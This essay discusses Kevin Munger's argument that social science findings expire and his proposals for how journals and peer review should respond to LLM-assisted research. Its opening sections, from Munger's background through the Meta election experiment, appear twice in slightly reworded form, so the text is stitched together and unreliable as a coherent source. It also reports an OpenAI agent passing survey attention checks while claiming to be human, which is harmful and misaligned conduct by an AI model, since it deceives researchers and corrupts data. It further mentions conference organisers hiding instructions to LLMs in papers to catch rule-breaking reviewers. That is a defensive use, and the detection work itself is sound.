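# Kevin Munger on how academic social science should respond to AI

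## Who Munger is, and why he thinks social science findings expire

Kevin Munger is a political scientist at the European University Institute in Florence who works on social media and politics. His books include *The Generation Gap* (2022), about baby boomers' hold on American politics and culture, and *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024). Since July 2020 he has written a newsletter, *Never Met a Science*, about the internet, politics and metascience, the study of scientific practice, usually with the aim of reforming it. He also co-edits the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*. He argues that quantitative social science had serious faults before AI arrived and that AI makes them harder to ignore: findings go out of date, journals depend on reviewers volunteering their time, and universities give credit for little besides journal articles. He made the point about findings going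 out of date early in his work, and much of what he proposes is based on it.

A social scientist who finishes a study writes a paper and sends it to a journal. The editor either rejects it at once or asks other researchers in the field to assess it, which is called peer review. The editor then decides based on their reports, often after a round or two of revision. A project can easily take years to get from idea to print. Universities consider researchers' published papers when they hire and when they decide whether to grant tenure, a permanent post.

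Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and code, have quickly entered this process. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and coding agents such as Claude Code use them to write and run analysis code with little supervision. Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) describes 26 add-on skills for Claude Code that cover the whole research workflow, from the initial puzzle to the journal submission.

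### The bots that Twitter banned

Munger traces his worry to his first experiment as a graduate student, which he published in 2017 as *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*. He collected a sample of white men who had harassed people on Twitter with anti-black slurs, and rebuked them using accounts he controlled ("bots"). Some bots appeared to be white men and others black men, and some had many more followers than others. Men rebuked by a white bot with many followers significantly reduced their use of a racist slur over two months of data.

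Several fellow students wanted to adapt the method, and he gave them his code. Twitter suspended their bots almost immediately. Munger (2025) writes in *Metascience Manquè* that they could only have run the experiment earlier, when Twitter policed bots less strictly.

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result recurs. In an ordinary failed replication, researchers repeat the original procedure, get a different result, and begin to suspect that the first one was a fluke. Munger's colleagues never got as far as a new result. Even if they had got a different one ten years later, it would not have told them much about the original, since both results could be right for their dates. Temporal validity is how well a finding from one time holds at a later time, and it can be low even for a study that anyone could have replicated the following month.

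### The argument, stated exactly

In the working paper *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) treats temporal validity as a kind of external validity, which is whether a result holds beyond the people and place studied. Temporal validity concerns whether the result will hold in the future, which matters to anyone who means to use a finding because they will always be applying it after the study was done.

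He builds on conditions that the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer set out in 2005 for carrying the measured effect of a job-training programme from one location to another. Let X stand for the covariates, the relevant characteristics of people and their surroundings. Among people with the same X, location must make no further difference to how they would fare with or without the training. Every value of X must also turn up in the location studied, which is the support condition. Finally, which version of the training people happen to get must be unrelated to how they would respond to it. If all this holds, the average effect in the new location is the effect at each value of X, weighted by how common that value is there:

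effect in target = Σ [effect at x] × [share of the target population with X = x]

Munger objects that the list of possible values of X grows with time. His example is government censorship and protest. No study before the mid-2000s could include people with smartphones, because hardly anyone had one. After smartphones spread, the first term in the sum was missing for a large part of the population, and more data from the 1990s could not supply it. Researchers can in principle fill a gap between two countries by running the study in the second country, but they cannot run a study in next year's conditions.

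He adds a rate of change, r, and a rate of knowledge decay, d, both of which vary by subject. The notation is loose, because he defines r as the shortest interval in which a new covariate appears, which would shrink as change speeds up, yet he has r increase. This doesn't affect his argument, which applies only when the new covariate changes the effect being studied. His case is strongest for online behaviour, and he grants that for most social science questions other sources of error are more pressing.

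A later article, *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023), condenses this into a contradiction: external validity requires knowledge of the target, the target context for prediction is in the future, and we cannot have knowledge of the future. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) quote it in a reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. Munger's conclusion applies to what he calls the agnostic researcher, who wants results that don't depend on strong assumptions about how the world works. Such a researcher can still predict, but must at some point appeal to theory, or to a judgement that the new situation is similar enough to the old one. The rigour of the original experiment does not make that judgement rigorous.

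Munger's working paper with Drew Dimmery, *Temporal Generalization*, partly answers how much this matters in practice. He thinks it is the best paper he has written. Its abstract, which appears under the title *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, describes statistical bounds on how uncertainty about a causal estimate grows as the estimate ages, under stricter or looser assumptions. The bounds use the Wasserstein divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which lets the method weaken the support condition. In the paper's empirical example, the real variation in effects over time tends to be much larger than the statistical uncertainty that researchers report.

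A hypothetical example shows why publication delay makes things worse. If a finding loses half its relevance every year and takes two years to publish, a quarter of its relevance is left when it appears. If it loses half every six months, only about 6% is left, and cutting the delay to six months would raise that to 50%. Real decay may not be so smooth. Expertise in reading the Soviet Union's secretive communications, one of Munger's own examples, kept its value for decades and then lost most of it after 1989.

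### An experiment at the limit of what money can buy

Findings expire even when the work is careful, as Munger's favourite example shows. For the 2020 US presidential election, seventeen independent academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a $25 million project. They could run experiments that outsiders cannot, such as replacing some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, a newsletter post from July 2024, Munger calls the experiments beautiful but asks what anyone learned from them.

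In one experiment, people who deactivated Facebook reported voting for Trump slightly less, by 0.026 units (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.046). After the team adjusted for the number of comparisons, the result just missed the threshold they had set in advance. Nobody can repeat the experiment, because Meta is unlikely to agree to it again and the platforms have changed. Under pressure from TikTok, Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so when the feed study came out in 2023, it described a product that no longer existed.

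The team had cautioned readers against generalising beyond the sample and the period, but suggested that the results could inform their prior beliefs about social media and elections. Munger does not object to that in principle, but he does object that nobody recorded what those beliefs were before the studies or how far they moved afterwards. This seems to me a fair complaint, given the care that went into the rest of the project, and an easy one to fix, since he had already pointed to proposals for systematically eliciting experts' priors in 2019.

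## Who Munger is, and why he thinks social science findings expire

Kevin Munger is a political scientist at the European University Institute in Florence who works on social media and politics. His books include *The Generation Gap* (2022), about baby boomers' hold on American politics and culture, and *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024). Since July 2020 he has written *Never Met a Science*, a newsletter about the internet, politics and metascience, which is the study of how scientists work, usually with the aim of reforming how they do it. He co-edits the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*. He argues that quantitative social science had serious faults before AI arrived and that AI makes them harder to ignore: findings go out of date, journals depend on the goodwill of unpaid reviewers, and universities give little credit for anything but journal articles. He made the point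 about findings going out of date early in his work, and much of what he proposes depends on it.

A social scientist who finishes a study writes it up as a paper and sends it to a journal. The editor either rejects it at once or asks other researchers in the field to assess it, which is called peer review. The editor then decides based on their reports, often after a round or two of revision. Universities consider a researcher's published papers when deciding whether to hire them and whether to grant them tenure, a permanent post. A project can easily take years to get from idea to print.

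Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have quickly entered this process. They are trained on text and can write, summarise and code. Coding agents, such as Claude Code, use them to write and run analysis code with little supervision. Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) describes 26 add-on skills for Claude Code that together cover the whole research workflow, from the initial puzzle to the journal submission.

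### The bots that Twitter banned

Munger traces his worry to his first experiment as a graduate student, published in 2017 as *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*. He collected a sample of white men who had harassed people on Twitter with anti-black slurs, and rebuked them using accounts he controlled ("bots"). Some bots appeared to be white men and others black men, and some had many more followers than others. Men rebuked by a white bot with many followers significantly reduced their use of a racist slur over two months of data.

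Several fellow students wanted to adapt the method, and he gave them his code. Twitter suspended their bots almost immediately. Munger (2025) recounts in *Metascience Manquè* that they could only have run the experiment earlier, when Twitter policed bots less strictly.

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result recurs. Usually, when a replication fails, researchers follow the original procedure, get a different result, and begin to suspect that the first was a fluke. Munger's colleagues never got as far as a new result. Even if they had got a different one ten years after the original, they would have learned little about the original, because both results could be right for their dates. Temporal validity is the degree to which a finding made at one time holds at a later time, and it can be low even for a study that anyone could have replicated the following month.

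### The argument, stated exactly

In the working paper *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) treats temporal validity as a kind of external validity, which is whether a result holds beyond the people and place studied. Temporal validity is whether the result will hold in the future, which is always when anyone using it would need it to hold.

He builds on conditions that the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer set out in 2005 for carrying the measured effect of a job-training programme from one location to another. Let X stand for the covariates, the relevant characteristics of people and their surroundings. Among people with the same X, location must make no further difference to how they would fare with or without the training. Every value of X must also turn up in the location studied, which is the support condition. Finally, which version of the training people happen to get must be unrelated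 to how they would respond to it. If all this holds, the average effect in the new location is the effect at each value of X, weighted by how common that value is there:

effect in target = Σ [effect at x] × [share of the target population with X = x]

Munger objects that the list of possible values of X grows with time. His example is the effect of government censorship on protest. No study before the mid-2000s could include people with smartphones, because hardly anyone had one. Once smartphones had spread, researchers had no estimate of the effect for a large part of the population, and more data from the 1990s could not supply it. Researchers can in principle fill a gap between two countries by running the study in the second country, but they cannot run a study now under next year's conditions.

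He adds a rate of change, r, and a rate of knowledge decay, d, both of which differ between subjects. He defines r as the shortest interval in which a new covariate appears, but then has r rise as change speeds up, when an interval would shrink. This inconsistency does not affect the argument, which does require that the new covariate change the effect being studied. Munger grants that other sources of error are more pressing for most social science questions, and his case is strongest for online behaviour.

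A later article, *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023), reduces this to a contradiction, which Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) restate in a reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. External validity requires knowledge of the target, but the target of a prediction lies in the future, and nobody has knowledge of the future. The conclusion applies to what Munger calls the agnostic researcher, who wants results that don't depend on strong assumptions about how the world works. Researchers can still make predictions, but at some point they must appeal to theory or judge that the new situation is similar enough to the old one, and the rigour of an experiment does not extend to that judgement.

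Munger's working paper with Drew Dimmery, *Temporal Generalization*, which he thinks is the best he has written, partly answers how much this matters in practice. The abstract, titled *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, describes statistical bounds on how uncertainty about a causal estimate grows as the estimate ages, under stricter or looser assumptions. The bounds use the Wasserstein divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which allows a weaker version of the support condition. In the paper's empirical example, real variation in effects over time tends to be much larger than the statistical uncertainty that researchers report.

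Publication delay can leave a finding much less relevant by the time it appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding loses half its relevance every year and takes two years to publish. A quarter of its relevance is left at publication. If it instead loses half every six months, about 6% is left. Cutting the delay to six months would raise that to 50%, with no improvement in the study. Real decay need not be so smooth. Expertise in reading the Soviet Union's secretive communications, one of Munger's examples, kept its value for decades and then lost much of it after 1989.

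### An experiment that nobody can repeat

Careful research has the same problem. In a $25 million project on the 2020 US presidential election, seventeen independent academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They could run experiments that outsiders cannot, such as replacing some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, a July 2024 newsletter post, Munger calls the experiments beautiful but asks what anyone learned from them.

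In one of them, deactivating Facebook lowered self-reported votes for Trump by 0.026 units, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.046. After a statistical adjustment, the result just missed the team's preset threshold. A repeat is out of the question because Meta is unlikely to agree to one and the platforms have changed. Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok, so the feed study described a product that no longer existed by the time it came out in 2023.

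The team cautioned readers against generalising beyond the sample and the period, but suggested that the results could inform their prior beliefs about social media and elections. Munger accepts that in principle, but complains that nobody recorded what those beliefs were beforehand or how far they moved. The complaint is fair, and the omission would be easy to fix with methods for eliciting experts' priors, which he had already pointed to in 2019.

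### Which findings keep

Jang and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee a causal estimate will hold in the future, but they think this is less serious than it sounds because every causal estimate needs assumptions. Even a randomised trial has to assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. An assumption about time is of the same kind, and finding a tolerable one is ordinary scientific work. This argument considerably weakens the 2023 contradiction. It weakens Munger's work with Dimmery less, since that work is about how much uncertainty each assumption leaves.

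They also think a result can be useful after its numbers are out of date. Herbert Simon read germ theory as advice to look for a microorganism when one meets a disease, which is still good advice although many diseases have none. Researchers may also foresee some changes if they understand people's incentives. For example, people who make videos or posts adjust them to a platform's ranking system. The main disagreement is over whether rigorous causal knowledge is worth the resources it takes. Munger holds that it isn't where findings expire fast enough. Jang and colleagues reply that a fast-changing effect may be especially worth studying before it disappears. Estimates of how fast findings expire in each subject would help to settle this, but neither side supplies them.

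Some findings do last. A dated claim stays true as history, even when nobody can apply it any more. Findings about aspirin can last because it is a specific molecule, and next year's tablet will contain the same one. Some social regularities also hold in other places and years, if researchers have observed them widely enough. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii used 166 country-years of census data to study how the sexes of a couple's first two children affect whether they have more. With more than 50 country-years in the model, they could generally predict the effect in other country-years without bias. Munger replies that a strictly enforced two-child policy would push the effect to zero, whatever the earlier data showed.

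Munger himself prefers quantitative description, measuring what is the case without testing a causal claim. Old measurements remain useful as a record, and new ones are often cheap. The Pew Research Center was asking Americans about social media well before anyone saw its relevance to politics, and scholars who later wanted those answers could not have gone back to collect them. Causal researchers need description too, because it supplies the population shares in the sum above.

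### The quarrel with science reform

*Metascience Manquè* argues, roughly, that if findings expire, reforms that aim only to make them replicable miss a good part of the problem. The title refers to something that failed to become what it could have been. Over the past fifteen years or so, reformers have responded to failed replications with stricter statistics and with preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Munger thinks these reformers now study studies with the same outlook as before, treating the single study as the unit of knowledge and saying little about how knowledge should accumulate across studies.

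Munger also thinks the reformers mistook one subfield's troubles for everyone's. Social psychology struggled badly after its leading journal published an apparent proof of extrasensory perception, and reformers were soon describing a crisis of the "scientific community". Meanwhile, computer scientists, vaccine developers and the people making solar panels cheaper were doing very well. He gives a political explanation, which is that young reformers could not beat the senior figures in their own subfields, so they appealed to *Science*, *Nature* and the wider public, where they needed bold general claims to win. In another post, *The Incoherence of Science Reform*, he adds that this environment favours simple, strict rules that fit on a checklist.

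The reformers have a good reply. *Credibility Beyond Replicability*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes a movement that has already widened its aims to four validities: sound statistics, sound causal inference, measures that capture what they claim to, and results that generalise. Munger's argument also requires replication as a first filter, because a result that was false when published cannot expire, and a prompt replication is the obvious way to detect the error. But the reply doesn't answer his point about the unit of knowledge, since a researcher can score well on all four validities one study at a time. Slough and Tyson (2025) are working on that problem in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, which builds a formal framework for accumulating evidence across studies and uses it to give replication a theoretical basis.

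### Research about LLMs

Munger called for a journal of quantitative description in one of his first newsletter posts. He soon founded one with Eszter Hargittai and Andy Guess, as he recounts in *Describing the Journal of Quantitative Description*. The journal charges no fees and, according to its *About the Journal* page, publishes no causal claims. Its subject, digital media, now includes AI, which is changing faster than anything else social scientists have tried to study.

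In his 2025 post *AI as Normal Science*, Munger observes that very little research on what ChatGPT can or cannot do stays relevant for even six months. A reviewer who objects that the new version of the model is better will often be right. For this reason, the journal's editors want studies of how people use LLMs, what output real users get, and how LLM-generated material circulates online. They do not want papers of the type he calls "We Asked ChatGPT Some Stuff, Here's What It Said". If only researchers read the output, it is of no interest as digital media, though he allows that computer scientists and linguists may have reasons to care. As an exception, the journal will consider audits, in which researchers give a system controlled prompts, if they compare several models or, better, places or dates.

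Munger goes too far when he calls it absurd to publish an audit from a single moment, as his own remarks about Pew show. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that LLM answers change often and that researchers typically cannot see past ones, so a dated snapshot may be the only evidence anyone will have of what voters read in a given month. But the Carnegie Endowment also wants to go beyond one-off audits, and repeated measurement can show things that a snapshot cannot. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks which of more than 400 social issues the models refuse to write about. It can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones.

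LLMs also threaten the tools that social scientists use to study everything else. Online surveys rely on attention checks, questions meant to catch respondents who are not reading or not human. Munger relays a report from a May 2025 meeting of the pollsters' association AAPOR, in which researchers tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser. It passed every attention check in the study, stayed consistent through the interview, and claimed to be human whenever the researchers asked. The test shows what an agent can do, but not how many paid respondents were using one.

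Munger proposes continuously measuring how well survey providers and attention checks perform and publishing the results in bare-bones form, because their performance now changes faster than anyone can publish papers about it. The model is computer science, where researchers share data and code and compete on common benchmarks. But Jang and colleagues describe how companies adapt their models to do well on AI benchmarks. Similarly, a public list of the attention checks that still work would help people who want to defeat them as much as it would help researchers. Publishing pass rates without the questions would reduce that risk, but it would also make the rates harder to verify.

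### "AI" against "machine learning"

Munger has also helped to measure how his colleagues see these tools. Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, a team that included him and Sarah Rajtmajer of Pennsylvania State University, emailed 8,000 social scientists at 30 US universities. Half received a survey about "artificial intelligence" and half the same survey about "machine learning", the older term for algorithms that learn patterns from data. They analysed 284 complete responses, 143 about AI and 141 about machine learning. Higher scores mean more:

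| Question | Machine learning (mean) | AI (mean) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with core concepts | 2.72 | 3.19 | 0.00012 |
| Frequency of use in research | 2.09 | 2.36 | 0.046 |
| Acceptance in own research domain | 3.49 | 2.98 | 0.0001 |
| Usefulness to researchers in the field | 3.37 | 2.95 | 0.00014 |

Respondents knew AI better and used it somewhat more, but accepted it less and rated it less useful. The difference in use is the weakest of the four. PhD students accepted AI more than researchers at any other career stage, while acceptance of machine learning did not vary significantly with rank. Fewer than 4% of the people contacted gave usable answers, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the averages are a poor guide to the profession. The comparison between the two wordings is more reliable, because respondents were assigned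 a wording at random and the two groups had similar demographics.

Munger himself says that the specific numbers have limited temporal validity. In the AI half of the survey, 27% had never used AI in their research. In Anthropic's survey of early 2026, fewer than 20% had not tried a chatbot, though the samples and questions differ. The meaning of "AI" has also changed. In 15 follow-up interviews, most participants said the word made them think first of LLMs, and one equated it with ChatGPT and did not know what machine learning was. Before 2022 people would have understood the word differently, and its meaning may have changed again if a survey repeats it in five years.

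## How peer review should change when papers are cheap to produce

In November 2025 Munger hosted a meeting in Florence for editors of political science, communication and sociology journals on how their journals should adapt to LLMs. He and eight other editors then wrote *Peer Review 2027*, a preprint from January 2026. They warn that submissions are already rising and that LLMs could overwhelm the system. Their main claim is that peer review is an irreplaceably human part of social science, so if AI takes over some of the work of producing research, people should do more of the work of judging it.

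Munger gives his own account of the reasoning, including the detailed argument about incentives, in a newsletter post also called *Peer Review 2027*. He warns that his co-authors may not agree with all of it.

### Four possible systems

An equilibrium is a set of rules and habits that persists because no one gains by departing from it on their own. The editors compared whole equilibria because people can respond to a single reform in ways that undo it. For instance, a journal that speeds up its reviews may attract so many extra papers that the reviews slow down again. The editors considered whether each equilibrium would serve the various purposes of peer review and whether it would last.

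Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, lists the preprint's four scenarios, which differ in who uses AI. "Let it Rip" leaves everyone free to use it, so LLMs could review papers that other LLMs wrote. "Shut It Down" lets no one use it. "Only Editors and Reviewers Get To Use AI" would help journals with their workload, but authors would still be tempted to break the rules. In "Increase AI Production, Increase Human Evaluation", authors use AI and people put more effort into assessing the results.

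The editors favour the last of these, and Scalene describes it as the most likely. Munger's post gives less reason for confidence. He thinks peer review is already unstable, because each researcher gains by leaving the reviewing to others. More AI-assisted papers would make that worse, so the favoured scenario will last only if journals and universities change what they reward.

### Why a ban on authors would fail

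Munger accepts that research which leans heavily on LLMs may be worse and less varied. He opposes restricting authors because he thinks they would break the rules. Suppose an author gains g by using AI in spite of a ban, the journal has a probability p of proving it, and the penalty is s. The author does better by breaking the ban whenever

g > p × s

This notation, which is not Munger's, fits his comparison of AI use with plagiarism. An editor who suspects plagiarism can put the two texts side by side, so p is high and the journal can punish the author severely with little fear of a mistake. With AI there is usually no original to find, which lowers p. It also limits s, because few editors want to end a career over something that is only probable. Authors compete for the same journal space and the same jobs, so anyone who obeys the ban falls behind those who don't. Munger worries that the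 least scrupulous researchers may already be the heaviest users, because the present rules are unclear.

The premise that AI use is hard to detect needs some qualification. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the detector Pangram to study submissions to *Organization Science*, the management journal they help to edit. They cite an independent test in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts. But Pangram only examines prose, so it would miss an author who had a coding agent run the whole analysis and then wrote it up by hand. It also classified the editors' own article as fully human, although they had used AI to write code, outline sections and find better phrasing before revising heavily. A journal might therefore be able to enforce a ban on pasting in LLM text, but not one on using AI for research.

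### The arithmetic of desk rejection

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions a year and its reviewers can handle 500. The editor has to desk-reject (turn down without review) the other 500. If submissions rise to 5,000 and reviewing capacity stays the same, the desk-rejection rate rises from 50% to 90%. Doubling capacity would only bring it down to 80%, and getting back to 50% would take five times as much reviewing. More human effort alone can't absorb growth on that scale, so journals may also need to discourage submissions, as Munger anticipates.

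A desk rejection rate of 90% would do little harm if editors could pick out the good papers at a glance. If they could learn nothing from a quick read, raising the rate from 50% to 90% would cut the number of good papers that reach reviewers from 50 in every 100 to 10. Real editors are somewhere in between, but whether a paper reaches reviewers now depends much more on their first impression than it did.

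Reviewing capacity can grow. Silverchair, a publishing technology company, reports that the global pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, though a larger pool need not mean more finished reviews. Neyazi and Lawrence (2026) describe an April workshop of twenty journal editors, who thought the problem was less a shortage of reviewers than a habit of asking the same well-known people. Editors rarely ask capable researchers at smaller institutions. Asking them would help, but it would not increase reviewing capacity fivefold.

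### What one journal's files show

*Organization Science* provides the best evidence so far of what is happening inside a social science journal. Gartenberg and colleagues analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, using Pangram to score each abstract and review for signs of AI writing. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period is an imperfect baseline because OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through it, in November 2022. Still, the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so the growth came from those with more of it.

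Since ChatGPT's release, papers with high scores have done badly:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

This does not show that AI makes papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the relationship between AI scores and editors' decisions disappeared. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more. The extra work for the journal is the same either way.

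The journal coped by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This is close to what *Peer Review 2027* recommends, and it seems to have worked, in that almost none of the journal's published articles show heavy AI writing. But the editors are volunteers, some deputies handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, and Gartenberg and colleagues admit that "the humans are getting tired".

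They also looked at where the pressure comes from. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a list of journals. Some schools then published much more in those journals, and they matched 48 of these with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT appeared, submissions from the responsive schools grew faster, by about 0.1 a month per school, and the difference came from papers with signs of AI writing. They acknowledge that their measure of incentives is rough, but the result suggests that universities strongly influence g, the gain from using AI, and journals can't change that by themselves.

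Coding agents may not have had their full effect on journals yet. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the survey mentioned earlier, covered the previous six months. Regular users of coding agents reported posting around 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but there was no evidence that they submitted more to journals. The survey can't show that the agents caused the difference, because early adopters may have been more productive anyway, and the respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude. The extra papers may still have been on their way to journals in March 2026, or agents may be better at starting projects than finishing them. If the papers were only delayed, journals should expect another rise in submissions.

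### Fees, caps and a conference that tried one

Munger wants more money and prestige for evaluation, and he encourages journals to test LLMs on tasks such as checking that a paper's code reproduces its results. He says submission fees, which some journals already charge, may become necessary, with exemptions for researchers who have less money. A stronger option is a hard cap on how many papers an author can submit in a year or have under review at once. He says the group does not yet endorse caps because they would also hold back good research.

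A submission fee deters people more when their chances are worse. At *Organization Science*, a hypothetical $100 fee would cost authors about $840 per invitation to revise if their abstracts scored under 15%, and about $3,100 if they scored over 70%. That is the right pattern, but a university that pays bonuses for publications might cover the fee. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review, which would target volume more directly. They offer this for discussion, not as a recommendation, partly because it would penalise people who write many good papers.

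The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, allows no author to appear on more than five submissions to its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the organisers feared they would have too many papers to discuss properly. The 2025 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

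Nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without the cap, so the figure doesn't show that it had no effect. But a limit of five doesn't prevent the most ordinary kind of growth, in which every author submits two papers instead of one and total submissions double. A reader of Munger's newsletter suggested one submission per author per year. That would certainly restrict submissions, but it would be hard on students whose supervisor had already submitted a paper that year. A cap is also harder for journals to enforce than for an annual conference, because an author who reaches the limit at one journal can submit to another. Capping an author's total submissions would require journals to share their records.

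Another of STOC's rules may be more useful to social scientists. Each submission needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers don't have to detect AI use, because authors may use AI as long as one of them understands the result. Authors also spend time instead of money. But reviewers see who the authors are and hear their accents, which many social science journals try to prevent.

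### Checking code, and checking the policies

The evidence on reproducibility checks favours giving people AI tools over leaving the checks to AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues in which 103 teams assessed whether research could be reproduced. Teams working without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. The unassisted teams also found more coding errors. Munger's argument about temporal validity implies that the result for AI-led teams could go out of date quickly, so a journal should test current tools before relying on that result.

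The same reasoning applies to journal policies, which may stop working as the technology and people's habits change. *Peer Review 2027* therefore calls for policies that journals can revise, and for continuous data collection to guide the revisions. According to Scalene, the preprint proposes collecting disclosures of AI use, surveys of researchers, accounts from reviewers and editors, experiments, and rates of submission, desk rejection and acceptance. Most of this data would be cheap to collect, but the disclosures are the weakest part. An author who expects suspicion has good reason to leave the box unticked, and the editors at the April workshop wanted fuller reporting than a checkbox provides.

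### Reviewers can hide their AI use too

Munger wants stricter limits on LLMs for reviewers than for authors, because he thinks evaluation is the most important place to keep humans. But reviewers work in private, usually unpaid, and can have an LLM draft a report in minutes. If bans on LLM use by authors fail because nobody can detect violations, bans for reviewers will probably fail too. Some editors share this doubt. Neyazi and Lawrence report that workshop participants questioned whether it is "conceptually sustainable" to allow authors some AI-assisted writing while prohibiting all use by reviewers. Lawrence is a co-author of *Peer Review 2027*, and another co-author, Adam Berinsky, took part in the workshop.

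*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a total ban on LLMs or to a looser policy, which let reviewers use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work or draft the review. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The organisers had also caught several hundred offending reviews by hiding instructions to LLMs in the papers, and they rejected those reviewers' own submissions.

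The ban had some effect, since 91.5% of reviewers under the looser policy reported using an LLM. But many reviewers could state a preference between the policies, so people who dislike LLMs were probably more common under the ban. The difference is smaller in Pangram's estimates, which classify 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% under the looser policy. These figures probably overstate cheating, because detectors often misclassify human reviews polished by an LLM as LLM-written.

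Munger's position can survive this if authors and reviewers have different reasons to cheat. An author who obeys a ban falls behind rivals who break it, so each author who cheats puts pressure on the others to do the same. A reviewer who obeys loses some time, but a colleague's lazy report does not damage the reviewer's career. A ban on reviewers could therefore last longer with the same weak detection. This advantage is limited, because rising submissions make the time saved by cheating more valuable, and ICML's reviewers mentioned workload as a reason for breaking the rules.

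Requiring authors to review would spread that work. ICLR, another machine learning conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of other fully reviewed papers. But people who review only because they have to are likely to be the most tempted to delegate. Rewarding reviews has a similar problem. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a theoretical model of journals, shows how AI can bring an editor more reports that contain less information, and paying or crediting reviewers for each report would encourage this. The reward has to depend on the quality of the report, so an editor has to judge it, which takes more of the effort that journals are short of.

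Moving more reviewing to editorial boards may be easier. Editors know their board members, work with them repeatedly and can replace them. This fits Munger's call to give evaluation more prestige, although the editors at the April workshop complained that some board members already contribute little.

### The case for letting AI review

Other researchers think journals should openly use AI in peer review. Some reviewers already use it in secret, so *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes that each journal design AI assessments for its own needs and let authors contest them. The paper argues that the AI need not be better than a human reviewer, as long as it frees people for work that needs them. Suppose a review takes six hours, and an AI could do the routine checks that take up two of them. Reviewers who handled 500 papers could then handle 750 in the same time. With 5,000 submissions, the desk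 rejection rate would still be 85%, down from 90%.

The ICML experiment gives this view some support, since acceptance rates were almost the same under the ban (27.0%) and the looser policy (26.5%). Neither policy allowed LLMs to judge papers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did. At *Organization Science*, where over 30% of recent reviews show some AI writing, AI-heavy reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same paper, even after adjusting for each reviewer's habits. The AI-heavy reviews had no detectable effect on decisions, probably because editors ignored them.

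*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a given human raised, about as many as another human did, and roughly a quarter of its points had no human counterpart. It made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but its correct points were more often significant. On a separate measure, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0% and pairs of humans by only 3.1%. One AI reviewer could therefore usefully join a human panel, but adding several would bring more repetition than adding humans. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) also cites evidence that some models rate papers higher when they appear to come from prominent authors and institutions.

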